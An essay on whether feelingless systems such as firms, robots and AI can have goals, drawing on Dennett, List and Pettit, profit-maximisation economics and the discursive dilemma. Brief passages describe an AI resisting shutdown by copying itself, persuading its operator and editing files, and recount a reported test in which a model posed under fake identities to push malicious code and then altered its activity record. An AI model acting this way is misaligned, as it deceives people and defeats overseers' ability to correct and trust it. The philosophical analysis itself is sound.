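# Companies and markets as precedents for saying that a system without feelings has goals

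## What it means to say that a thing without feelings has a goal

People routinely describe things as wanting something, even when few of them believe those things have feelings. They say that companies seek profit and that a chess program tries to trap its opponent's queen. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what such talk means and whether any of it is literally true. The question matters in practice because many warnings about artificial intelligence refer to what a system is trying to achieve. Some of the talk is plainly loose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places "the computer wants" alongside "this book loves to be read" in a passage on the human habit of seeing purpose in objects.

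The sentence "Microsoft intends to increase profits", an example from the philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, would pass without comment in any newspaper. "The AI system wants to avoid being switched off" has the same form, but some people object to it. They argue that only a thing that feels can want, so a computer program, which feels nothing, cannot want to stay on, and a warning based on its wanting to stay on is unfounded. Whether or not this reasoning is sound, it applies equally to Microsoft.

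### Wanting as a role and wanting as a feeling

The word "want" can refer to a state that steers behaviour, to a feeling, or to both. Hunger is both. It steers a hungry person to the fridge, to the shop, or to a neighbour's door if the shop is closed. It also feels like something to be hungry, and philosophers call this experience, or phenomenal consciousness. A goal in the steering sense is a state that plays a role in producing behaviour, and a thing could in principle have such a state without experiencing anything.

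Most theories of desire define it by its functional role rather than by feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's 1984 formulation, on which wanting an outcome means having a tendency to do things that, if one's beliefs were true, would help to produce it. Timothy Schroeder rejects this account but still calls it the standard theory. The objector can appeal instead to the hedonic theory, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to have come about. If that theory is right and computers cannot have experiences, then computers have no desires.

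Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person might act purely out of duty, moved by a desire to do right that brings no pleasure. They add that if aliens made contact, humans could plausibly come to know that the aliens wanted things while still unsure whether they were conscious. Someone determined to reserve the word "desire" for felt states won't be persuaded by either case, but will then need another word for whatever makes an unfeeling alien plan and manoeuvre. Anyone in the alien's way has the same reason to worry, whichever word is used. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly argues that when an entity acts, the consequences matter more than whether it was conscious.

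A line of text can play the role of a goal. In 2023 Park and colleagues put software characters into a simulated town called Smallville. Each character ran on a language model, a program that produces text, together with files that recorded its observations, plans and goals. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little connects those conversations. The goal explains them whether or not the character felt any excitement about the party.

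### The robot that stands bottles upright

List turns the idea of a role into a definition. An intentional agent, on his account, has

- representational states, which encode how things are;
- motivational states, which encode how it would have things be;
- a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both.

In List's example of agency, he believes that there is tea in the kitchen, desires tea, and goes to the kitchen. He developed his account of agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes the conditions for agency in their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, as necessary and jointly sufficient, and feeling is not among them.

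In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) returns to List and Pettit's motivating example, a small robot whose one goal is to have the objects on a table top standing upright. Its receptors scan the glasses, cups and bottles and register which are lying on their side. When the robot detects a fallen bottle, it rolls to it, grips it and levers it up, adjusting to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Sometimes it fails, either through a fault in its representations, as when odd lighting misleads it about a bottle's position, or through a fault in its action, as when it knocks a bottle near the edge to the floor.

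Pettit says that agency requires more than pursuing a target, or a sunflower that turns to face the sun would count as an agent. Unlike the sunflower, the robot is flexible enough to keep to its goal across circumstances that call for quite different movements.

### Three ways of predicting what a thing will do

An observer cannot see whether a company or a computer has a motivational state and has to judge from its behaviour. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for doing so.

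An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, a player who has never seen a chess computer's code can predict that it will leave an opponent's knight alone if taking it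 would lose a rook a few moves later.

Dennett admits that the intentional stance is easy to apply. One can say that a lectern wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there, which correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because the attribution predicts nothing that the observer did not already know. Attributing goals to lightning is slightly more useful. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and this was a serviceable guide to protecting a water pump.

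Dennett argues that even if goals depend on a stance, they don't exist only in the observer's mind. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle. They could forecast the exact finger movements with which a broker dials in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

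### The trouble with thermostats

A thermostat has a state that varies with the room's temperature, as well as a setting and a switch that controls the boiler, so on a quick reading it meets all three of List's conditions. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains why it still sounds wrong to say that the thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees. A single statement about stimulus and response, that the switch closes whenever the temperature falls below 65, covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing.

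Bennett's contrasting example is an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The episodes have no single kind of stimulus or movement in common. They share only the fact that the animal does something likely to bring it food. Under what Bennett calls the unity condition, goal words are legitimate only where they tie together episodes that are otherwise disparate. He grants that things meet this condition to different degrees, but some don't meet it at all. The bottle robot meets it to a modest degree, since its various movements all leave things standing up.

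Dennett is more generous and treats the thermostat as a degenerate case of a believer. He notes that its internal state is hardly about heat, because the same device attached to a water tank or a train would regulate water level or speed. He then imagines a thermostat that can see when occupants are shivering and knows enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job and strengthens the case that its states are about the warmth of this particular room, even though none of the additions is a feeling.

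The same distinction applies to claims about shutdown. A program that always ignores one particular stop command in the same way has a fault that an engineer can describe without mentioning wants. Suppose instead that a system copied itself to another machine, talked its operator out of a restart and edited a scheduling file. If the only link between these actions was that each made the system more likely to keep running, a goal would help explain why it did all three.

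### Shorthand, useful fiction or literal truth

People who accept that Microsoft intends to increase profits can still disagree about what makes the sentence acceptable.

Saying that a company wants something may be shorthand for what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. Manuel Velasquez defended a view close to this in 1983. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his view as holding that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions while also shaping them. For AI, the shorthand reading fits some sentences much better than others. "The chatbot wants to sell you an upgrade" may well describe what the chatbot's owner wants. "The AI system wants to avoid being switched off" usually doesn't describe what its owner wants, because the people who worry about this have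 in mind an aim that no human in the company gave the system.

Someone else may treat the company's goal as a useful fiction. In what philosophers call as-if attribution, the speaker ascribes a goal to the company because doing so helps predict its behaviour, without claiming that the company really has one. Velasquez adopted this vocabulary in 2003. He argued that individual people have intrinsic intentions because each has a conscious mind in which intentions literally reside. A group of people has intentions only by analogy, or because somebody, often a legal system, has declared that others must treat it as if it had them. For language models, David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms quasi-agents, quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which let people discuss the behaviour without first settling whether the desires are real.

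List thinks the sentence is literally true. He holds that firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right, because social scientists cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and he extends this view to sophisticated AI systems.

Dennett declines to distinguish real believers from as-if believers. He counts a system as a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that this makes agency look too much like a product of interpretation, and he instead treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency. He compares successful interpretation to a driving licence, which is a good indicator that a person can drive but does not constitute the ability.

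Further evidence can outweigh an indicator that a machine has a goal. An investigator might examine the inside of a system that looked purposeful and find no stable state that functioned as a goal. List also argues that a description at one level does not make a description at another level false, in reply to critics who accept that describing AI as an agent is a useful heuristic but insist that there is only an algorithm underneath. For example, a citizen's preferences explain her vote even though neurons fire when she casts it.

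### The argument from precedent

With these distinctions in place, the comparison with companies becomes a short argument against the objector.

1. People rightly attribute goals to firms.
2. Firms do not feel anything.
3. So attributing a goal to a thing does not require that the thing feels.
4. So an AI system's lack of feeling, if it does lack feeling, does not refute a risk that someone states in terms of the system's goals.

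The argument reaches 3 by counterexample, since one clear case of a goal without feeling refutes the objector's claim that only a thing that feels can want. Few people would dispute the second premise, although some philosophers do. The argument is most open to challenge on the word "rightly" in the first premise.

If talk of a firm's goals is shorthand, the goal of raising profits belongs to its managers and shareholders, who have feelings, so the firm is not an example of a goal without feeling. If the talk is literally true, the firm is such an example. If it is a useful fiction, the firm is a weaker precedent, but still enough to support most warnings. Suppose that treating a system as though it wanted to keep running reliably predicts that it will interfere with its off switch. Its operators then have to plan for interference, whatever the truth about its inner life. Velasquez could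 accept this and still hold that only conscious minds have intrinsic intentions. The bottle robot avoids the shorthand problem because there are no people inside it to whom its goals might really belong, but it lacks the firm's great advantage as a precedent, which is that almost everyone already talks about firms as having goals.

The argument removes an objection but leaves open whether any given AI system has goals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats everyday practice as a reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence could overturn it. The paper is more cautious about consciousness. Goals are harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer can start from an animal's feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating and work back to what it believes. With a language model, the observer is unsure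 of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

Beliefs have proved easier to test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease and spotting the werewolf in a party game. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This is good evidence for something like List's representational states, but weaker evidence for motivational ones, because many of the prompts told the model which payoffs or thresholds to apply.

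A system might also have goal-like states without being an agent. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that an agent needs a consistent way to trade off its goals, or each action will undo what the last one achieved.

Some recent AI behaviour does look purposeful. Fourie recounts a cyber-security test in which the UK's AI Security Institute watched Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, research the people who maintained a piece of software, invent several fake identities and try to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie reads this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, meaning goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach its programmed ones. Staying switched on would be an obvious candidate. Barandiaran and Almendros, whom Fourie also cites,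 concluded in 2025 that language models are not agents at all, because an agent must set its own boundaries and have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, as living things do. Since their argument is based on what life requires and not on feeling, it needs a separate answer.

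## The profit-maximising firm in economics

Economists are unusually precise about the goals they attribute to firms. In the textbook theory of the firm, the goal is to maximise profit, and the theory predicts very little without it. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the description of *homo economicus*, the self-interested and fully rational agent of economic theory, better than any human being does. Economics is therefore a good place to look for cases where people are right to attribute goals to firms, if there are any.

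### What the goal does in a calculation

Consider a small firm that can sell everything it makes at the market price of 12 per unit. Making q units costs it 20 + 2q + 0.5q². The 20 is a fixed cost such as rent, the 2q might be materials, and the last term rises faster and faster with output, as overtime and breakdowns do. The firm's profit is its revenue minus its cost:

12q − (20 + 2q + 0.5q²) = 10q − 0.5q² − 20

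These facts alone don't determine how much the firm will produce. It could make 4 units for a profit of 12, or 16 units for the same profit. To predict output, the economist has to assume that the firm wants as much profit as possible. An extra unit brings in 12 and adds roughly 2 + q to costs, so raising output increases profit until 2 + q reaches 12, at 10 units. Revenue is then 120, cost is 90 and profit is 30.

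Suppose the government imposes a tax of 2 per unit. An extra unit now costs roughly 4 + q, which reaches 12 at 8 units. The economist therefore predicts that output will fall from 10 to 8 and profit from 30 to 12. If the firm kept making 10 units, its profit would be only 10.

The prediction uses a goal (profit), a constraint (the price, the costs and the tax) and an assumption that the firm knows its own situation. Feelings are not an input, so the predicted output is 8 whether the manager resents the tax or approves of it.

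### Leaves, billiards and firms that survive by luck

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can successfully predict a firm's behaviour by assuming it maximises profit, even if nobody at the firm calculates how to do so. He began with the problem that maximising profit isn't a well-defined goal when the future is uncertain, because a firm then has to choose between ranges of possible outcomes. If one venture has a higher average return than another but also a greater chance of a heavy loss, neither is clearly the "maximum", so a manager can't choose between them just by trying to maximise profit.

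Alchian's alternative was selection, in which firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had any petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where the traffic would be, although no traveller had planned anything. If the petrol were moved to another road, the traffic would move too, because travellers stranded on that road could set off again.

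The same reasoning can explain the response to the tax. Suppose three firms have the costs given above and, out of habit, always make 6, 10 and 14 units respectively. Before the tax, all three are profitable and their average output is 10. After the tax, the first two make a profit of 10 each, while the third loses 6 and eventually closes. The average output of the survivors is 8. Average output has fallen without any firm having reacted to the tax, although the exact match with the textbook answer depends on these particular numbers. Alchian gave a similar example about wages. Even if every businessman truthfully reported that he ignored a wage rise when deciding how many people to employ, firms that used less labour would have lower costs and a better chance of surviving.

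This kind of selection is only a loose filter, though, because, as Alchian stressed, a firm needs positive profit to survive, not maximum profit. Before the tax, the firm in the example makes money at any whole number of units from 3 to 17, so firms that only had to stay solvent could be scattered across that range. They come closer to 10 only if more efficient rivals squeeze them or if they learn. Alchian therefore added imitation and trial and error, and he said he was not denying that purposeful behaviour exists. He claimed that motive and foresight are sufficient but not necessary for the economist's predictions. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the origins of Alchian's paper, reports that the paper found admirers among both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation.

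In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) proposed that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they are usually denser on the south side of a tree and that this changes if something shades that side. Friedman was also confident that an expert billiard player would shoot as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, because he thought a player who couldn't get much the same result would not be an expert.

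Friedman held that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and expanded each activity until the extra cost equalled the extra revenue. He based this partly on selection, since a business that strays too far from this behaviour tends to lose resources, and partly on the many times economists had applied the hypothesis without it failing. He gave no weight to businessmen's own accounts of how they set prices, and compared using them to test the theory with testing a theory of longevity by asking octogenarians how they had lived so long.

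Friedman also explained that a long list of rules about level fields, northern slopes and neighbouring trees could replace "leaves seek sunlight", but the goal sums up the list and shows how to extend it. This resembles Bennett's requirement that a goal tie together otherwise disparate episodes. Leaves are still a poor case for literal goals, because the whole list is also covered by one simple mechanism, that leaves grow better where there is more light. Friedman preferred that explanation because it belonged to a more general theory. No comparably simple mechanism covers everything a firm does when its rent rises, a supplier fails or a competitor opens across the road.

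A firm that aims at profit and a firm that merely has profitable habits can look identical while conditions are stable, but they respond differently to change. Suppose the government announces the tax a year ahead. The firm that aims at profit may lobby against the tax or move its factory over the border before it takes effect, while the other firm keeps making 10 units and finds out later whether it can afford to.

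As-if attributions are also limited to the purpose for which somebody has tested them. Friedman's example was basing-point pricing, in which sellers quote delivered prices as though all their goods came from the same place. He said the assumption that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly, might predict very well which industries will adopt this system, but might still not predict whether investigators would find the letters and memorandums that courts treat as evidence of a conspiracy.

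### The firm as a web of contracts

Some economists reject the idea that a firm has aims of its own. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described the firm as a legal fiction, a device that allows the law to treat an organisation as an individual. It serves as a "nexus" for contracts among owners, employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. On this view, those people have goals, which often conflict, and the firm's behaviour is the outcome of the agreements they reach. Jensen and Meckling compared this with the behaviour of the wheat market, which people seldom mistake for an individual. They thought it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. Firms' social responsibility was being debated at the time, and Gindis, in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, interprets the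 definition as a response to American society and politics in the early and mid-1970s.

Jensen and Meckling's theory explains why a firm might fail to maximise its value even though everyone connected with it is competent. Suppose the sole owner of a company spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office than the business needs, and so becomes $100,000 poorer. If the owner had first sold 90 per cent of the shares and stayed on as manager, the same office would have cost the manager only $10,000, and the other shareholders would have paid the rest. After the sale, the manager has more reason to spend on offices and, more seriously in Jensen and Meckling's view, less reason to take the trouble to find profitable new ventures.

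Investors can foresee this and will pay less for their shares. In Jensen and Meckling's basic model, the founder therefore bears the whole expected loss at the time of the sale. Shareholders can pay for monitoring, and managers can accept restrictions, but some loss usually remains. Jensen and Meckling called the combined cost of the monitoring, the restrictions and the remaining loss "agency costs".

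This challenges List's case for taking firms' goals literally. List argues that we are provisionally justified in believing in those goals because we need them to explain what firms do, just as we are justified in believing in gravity. But Jensen and Meckling explained a good deal about companies, including why lenders restrict what borrowers may do and why managers volunteer for audits, while attributing goals only to people. At least some of the economics of the firm therefore doesn't require firms to have goals.

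It doesn't follow that all of it can. An economist can predict the response to the tax without knowing who has signed which contract, and someone who had only the contracts would struggle to predict it. By List's reasoning about levels of description, bargaining among a company's people doesn't show that the company has no goal. The comparison with the wheat market also leaves out that most companies have a board, a budget and some procedure for noticing that a plan has failed and adopting another. The wheat market has no such procedure, so it is a much less natural candidate for an intentional agent.

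### Which goal?

People who accept that firms have goals may still doubt that the goal is maximum profit. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited information and time, proposed that firms "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching when they find an option that is good enough by some standard. Jensen and Meckling objected that the word is misleading, because stopping early can be the best policy once the time and money spent searching are counted. William Baumol suggested in 1959 that large companies pursue sales, as long as their profit is acceptable.

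Richard Cyert and James March went further in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), describing a firm as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. The production department may want long, steady runs of one product, while the sales department wants variety and full warehouses. A firm can handle such conflicts by attending to one goal this month and another the next, without ranking them. It would be doubtful whether a company that always did this counted as an agent by Shea's standard, which requires a consistent way of trading goals off.

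The worked example shows how an observer could tell some of these goals apart. The table compares three versions of the firm with the same costs and market price. The satisficing version starts at 10 units and changes its output only if its profit drops below 10. The third version produces as much as it can without making a loss.

| Goal | Output at first | Output after a tax of 2 per unit | Output after a fixed annual fee of 10 instead |
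|---|---|---|---|
| As much profit as possible | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| A profit of at least 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| As much output as possible without a loss | 17.7 | 12.9 | 16.3 |

The profit-maximiser and the satisficer behave the same way in the first column. The tax separates them, because the satisficer still makes exactly 10 and has no reason to change its output, while the profit-maximiser does. The fixed fee separates the profit-maximiser from the firm that wants volume, because a fee that is the same at every level of output does not change the most profitable output but shrinks the range of outputs at which the firm breaks even.

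A claim that a system has a goal can't be tested if its defenders stretch it to fit whatever happens. Friedman criticised one of his opponents, the economist R. A. Gordon, for doing this. Gordon had claimed that businesses have an irresistible tendency to price by average cost and aim for satisfactory profits, but then added that these might still be their objectives when they priced above or below cost. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict that.

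Defenders of profit maximisation can make the same mistake when they use the hypothesis to dismiss contrary evidence, because it then stops being a prediction. Francis (2025) quotes a brief from an appeal in a case against AT&T, in which the US government argued that a court must disregard evidence inconsistent with corporate-wide profit maximisation because no reasonable factfinder could find it credible.

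### Evidence from shops and car dealers

Supermarkets are a good test because they sell the same goods in rich and poor neighbourhoods and record every price. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most large American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. Their main analysis covered 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores from 64 chains, from 2006 to 2014.

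To find out whether this was a mistake, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated each store's price elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 per cent. In their model, a store with elasticity η maximises profit by charging η/(1 + η) times what an extra unit costs it. The best price is about 1.82 times that cost at an elasticity of −2.22, and about 1.55 times at −2.81, where shoppers are more sensitive to price. Stores near opposite ends of a single chain typically have these two elasticities, so prices at one end should be about 17 per cent higher than at the other. The actual gap averaged 0.4 per cent. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain could earn an extra $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by pricing store by store.

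The same chains fit the model much better when compared with each other. Chains with richer customers charged more than chains with poorer ones, by roughly the amount that would maximise profit. On a scale where 1 means that prices respond to customers exactly as profit maximisation requires, the figure was 0.83 between food chains and 0.09 between stores of the same chain. When 114 stores changed owners through mergers, their prices switched from the old chain's to the new chain's, although the shoppers and competition around them were much the same. Saying that a chain wants profit is therefore useful for predicting how expensive it will be overall, but not how its prices will differ between two of its towns.

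Managers and consultants told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that varying prices might damage a chain's image with its customers. If that damage were large enough, uniform prices would be profitable in the long run and not a mistake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow could not exclude this, but they suspected it was more of an after-the-fact justification. Few shoppers compare prices in Akron, Ohio, with prices in Milwaukee, and grocery chains that also sell petrol vary its price from place to place without much protest.

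DellaVigna and Gentzkow put more weight on inertia. A former executive at a large retailer said that a manager with budgets and regional targets to meet would respond to a clever pricing scheme with "Your science does not solve my job." This fits both Jensen and Meckling's picture of managers with their own interests and Cyert and March's picture of departments that bargain.

Unprofitable behaviour can also come from a false belief, just as odd lighting makes Pettit's robot misjudge the position of a bottle. The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain found a case in Israel, which in 2014 banned prices that required discontinued coins. Shoppers pay too much attention to the leftmost digit of a price, so products sell much better at 4.99 than at 5.00. About 45 per cent of supermarket prices had ended in 99, and the best replacement was 90. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Firms Have Partial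 Knowledge* (2025), about 40 per cent of prices changed to that ending, but another 20 per cent changed to 00, and going from 4.99 to 5.00 instead of 4.90 reduced demand by 5 to 9 per cent.

The supermarkets then corrected their prices. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that the share ending in 00 fell to between 5 and 8 per cent within a year and to about 3 per cent by 2018–19. A chain with no interest in profit would have had little reason to make that change. The original mistake shows that the firms did not know enough. Correcting it is better evidence that they were aiming at profit than setting the right prices on the first day would have been, because they could have done that by luck.

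Other recent work finds faults in what firms know or remember. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, found that firms forecast remarkably badly and that stronger incentives to be accurate helped only modestly. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?*, tested how firms responded when a financial technology company offered them lower fees. Reminders increased the number of firms that accepted by 15 per cent. A reminder doesn't make an offer more valuable, so presumably some firms would otherwise have missed out because they had forgotten about it.

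Alchian and Friedman both expected competition to limit such errors. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, tested this on 4,170 American dealerships of one car manufacturer between 2017 and 2019. Each year the manufacturer offered dealers two bonus contracts, one with bigger bonuses and a higher entry fee. Huffman and colleagues compared what each participating dealer earned with what the same sales would have earned under the other contract. In 20 per cent of cases the dealer had chosen the less profitable contract, which cost it an average of $18,453 a year.

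Some of this was bad luck, because dealers had to choose before they knew their sales, but many of the errors were predictable from past sales. A few dealers may also have had a slightly different goal. In 2018 and 2019 the more expensive contract doubled both the fees and the bonuses, which doubled any loss as well as any gain, so a cautious dealer could reasonably have turned it down. This is an example of Alchian's difficulty about uncertainty, because the same choice is a mistake for a firm that wants only the highest average profit but sensible for one that also wants to avoid a bad year.

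Competition reduced the dealers' errors but didn't eliminate them. Huffman and colleagues estimated that dealers would choose wrongly 34 per cent of the time under monopoly and 16 per cent under perfect competition. The improvement came mainly from dealers changing their choices, and the results were largely the same among dealers that stayed in business for all three years. This doesn't refute Alchian, because three years is a short time for selection to work. But it suggests that, unlike his travellers on the roads out of Chicago, these dealers were responding to competitive pressure.

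Armstrong and Huck (2010) point out that a profit-maximising firm can have an incentive to mimic irrational behaviour. For example, a firm with a reputation for fighting price wars at any cost may never have to fight one, because its rivals stay away. An observer who saw one ruinous price cut might conclude that the firm cared more about beating its rivals than about money, but might revise that view after watching it for ten years.

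Several leading AI companies say that they put social welfare first, and this claim can be tested in the same way. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo worked out how a firm that meant it should set its prices. A firm that valued both profit and welfare should charge less than a profit-maximiser, with prices closer to the cost of supplying an extra unit. A firm concerned chiefly with keeping the labour market stable should charge more than a profit-maximiser, presumably so that customers adopt AI more slowly. If a company claimed either aim but charged the profit-maximising price, its customers would have reason to doubt that the aim governed its pricing. A low price would be weaker evidence of good intentions, since a company trying to drive out competitors might charge the same.

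## A committee that reaches a verdict most of its members reject

Jensen and Meckling attributed goals only to the people connected with a firm. On the simplest version of that view, you could work out the firm's position on a question by counting how many of those people hold each view. This method can fail even for a group of three, and List and Pettit based much of their case for group agents on that failure.

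### Three judges and a contract

The example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses it to introduce a general theory. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable (r) exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's conduct breached that kind of contract (q). Judge A accepts p and q, and therefore r. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. Judge C thinks the conduct would have breached such a contract, but that the contract was never valid.

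| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | r: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. A court that adopted the majority answers would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable for the breach. This can happen because A and B form the majority for p, A and C form the majority for q, and only A belongs to both.

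Pettit called the problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent by sometimes overruling a majority.

The pattern is not especially rare. Each judge can hold any of four consistent positions, so three judges can combine in 64 ways, 6 of which produce the contradiction. If every combination were equally likely, the contradiction would occur in about one case in eleven. The real figure is probably lower, since judges who have heard the same evidence tend to agree.

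### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

It is tempting to blame majority voting. List and Pettit proved that a much wider class of rules has the same problem. By a rule they mean any method that takes each member's answers to a set of connected questions and produces the group's answers. They set three conditions for it:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' answers, provided that each member's own answers are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
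- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member gave which answers, so nobody's opinion has extra weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

They also held the group to the standards of a rational individual. For every proposition, the group has to accept either it or its negation, but never both, and has to accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts. The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all these requirements when a group of two or more people has to judge p, q, "both p and q" and "not both p and q".

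The three-judge case is enough to show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat propositions with equal support alike. In the table, p has two supporters (A and B), q has two (A and C), and "not both" has two (B and C), so the group must accept all three or reject all three. It can't accept all three, because p and q together contradict "not both". If it rejects all three, it must accept "both", because it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies p, which it has also rejected. The argument holds whether the rule requires a simple majority, two-thirds or anything else.

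The proof extends to any larger odd number of judges by adding them in pairs, with one judge in each pair accepting p and q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter each to p, q and "not both", so the three totals stay equal. With an even number of judges, the group can split equally between "both" and "not both", and it then has to accept either both of these contradictory propositions or neither.

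List and Pettit note that the result doesn't depend on the word "and", since other logical connectives cause similar problems. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, cite later work that showed which sets of propositions a group can judge consistently under a related set of conditions.

Real committees manage to be consistent, so they must be giving something up. Some may rely on their members' opinions converging. Suppose the members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. But a group can't count on its members' opinions lining up this way. A group could also let one person decide everything, but it would then ignore what everyone else knows.

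A group can also stay consistent by requiring very large majorities. If there are k questions, it accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from each accepted answer, so at least one member must agree with all of them, and that member is consistent. With three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all three judges on the court would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any question, so the court wouldn't decide any of them.

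List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity by treating some questions as prior to others. In premise-based voting, the judges vote on the premises, p and q, and the court derives its verdict from the results. Here it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. In conclusion-based voting, the judges vote only on liability, r, and the court finds the defendant not liable. The court then has no settled explanation for its verdict, because it could restore consistency by rejecting either p or q. List and Pettit acknowledge that a group's members may disagree about which questions come first, and that no independent standard identifies the right ones.

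### A decision that nobody supports

With two premises, at least one member must agree with the group's conclusion, because any two majorities of the same group share a member. With three premises, it is possible for nobody to agree. List and Pettit imagine the employees who own a company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should give it up if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

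| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company, voting on premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company gives up the pay rise, though all of its owners think this is a mistake. The conclusion is a plan of action, so the dilemma affects what a group sets out to do as well as what it believes. A newspaper report that the company wanted to spend the money on a guard could not be shorthand for saying that its owners wanted to, because none of them did.

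Dividing the work between departments can have the same effect. In *Redundant Group Agency*, the philosopher Lars Moen describes a group in which one set of experts decides whether p is true and another decides whether p implies q. Suppose a company's engineers decide whether a ladder meets the industry's strength standard, while its safety staff decide whether a ladder that meets the standard is safe to sell. The engineers think the ladder is unsafe because it meets the standard but the standard is too lax. The safety staff also think it is unsafe, but because it fails a standard they consider strict enough. Each department reports only on its own question, so the company concludes that the ladder is safe, even though nobody has lied or made an error of logic. Moen treats this as a very special case, but companies routinely divide questions between departments.

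### What fixes the group's view

The judges' answers and the voting rule together determine the verdict, so none of this requires a group mind separate from the members. Philosophers say that the group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members, meaning that the attitudes cannot differ unless something about the members differs. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, notes that Pettit accepts this and counts members' actions, as well as their judgements, among the facts that determine the group's view. Those actions matter because a voting rule works only if people follow it.

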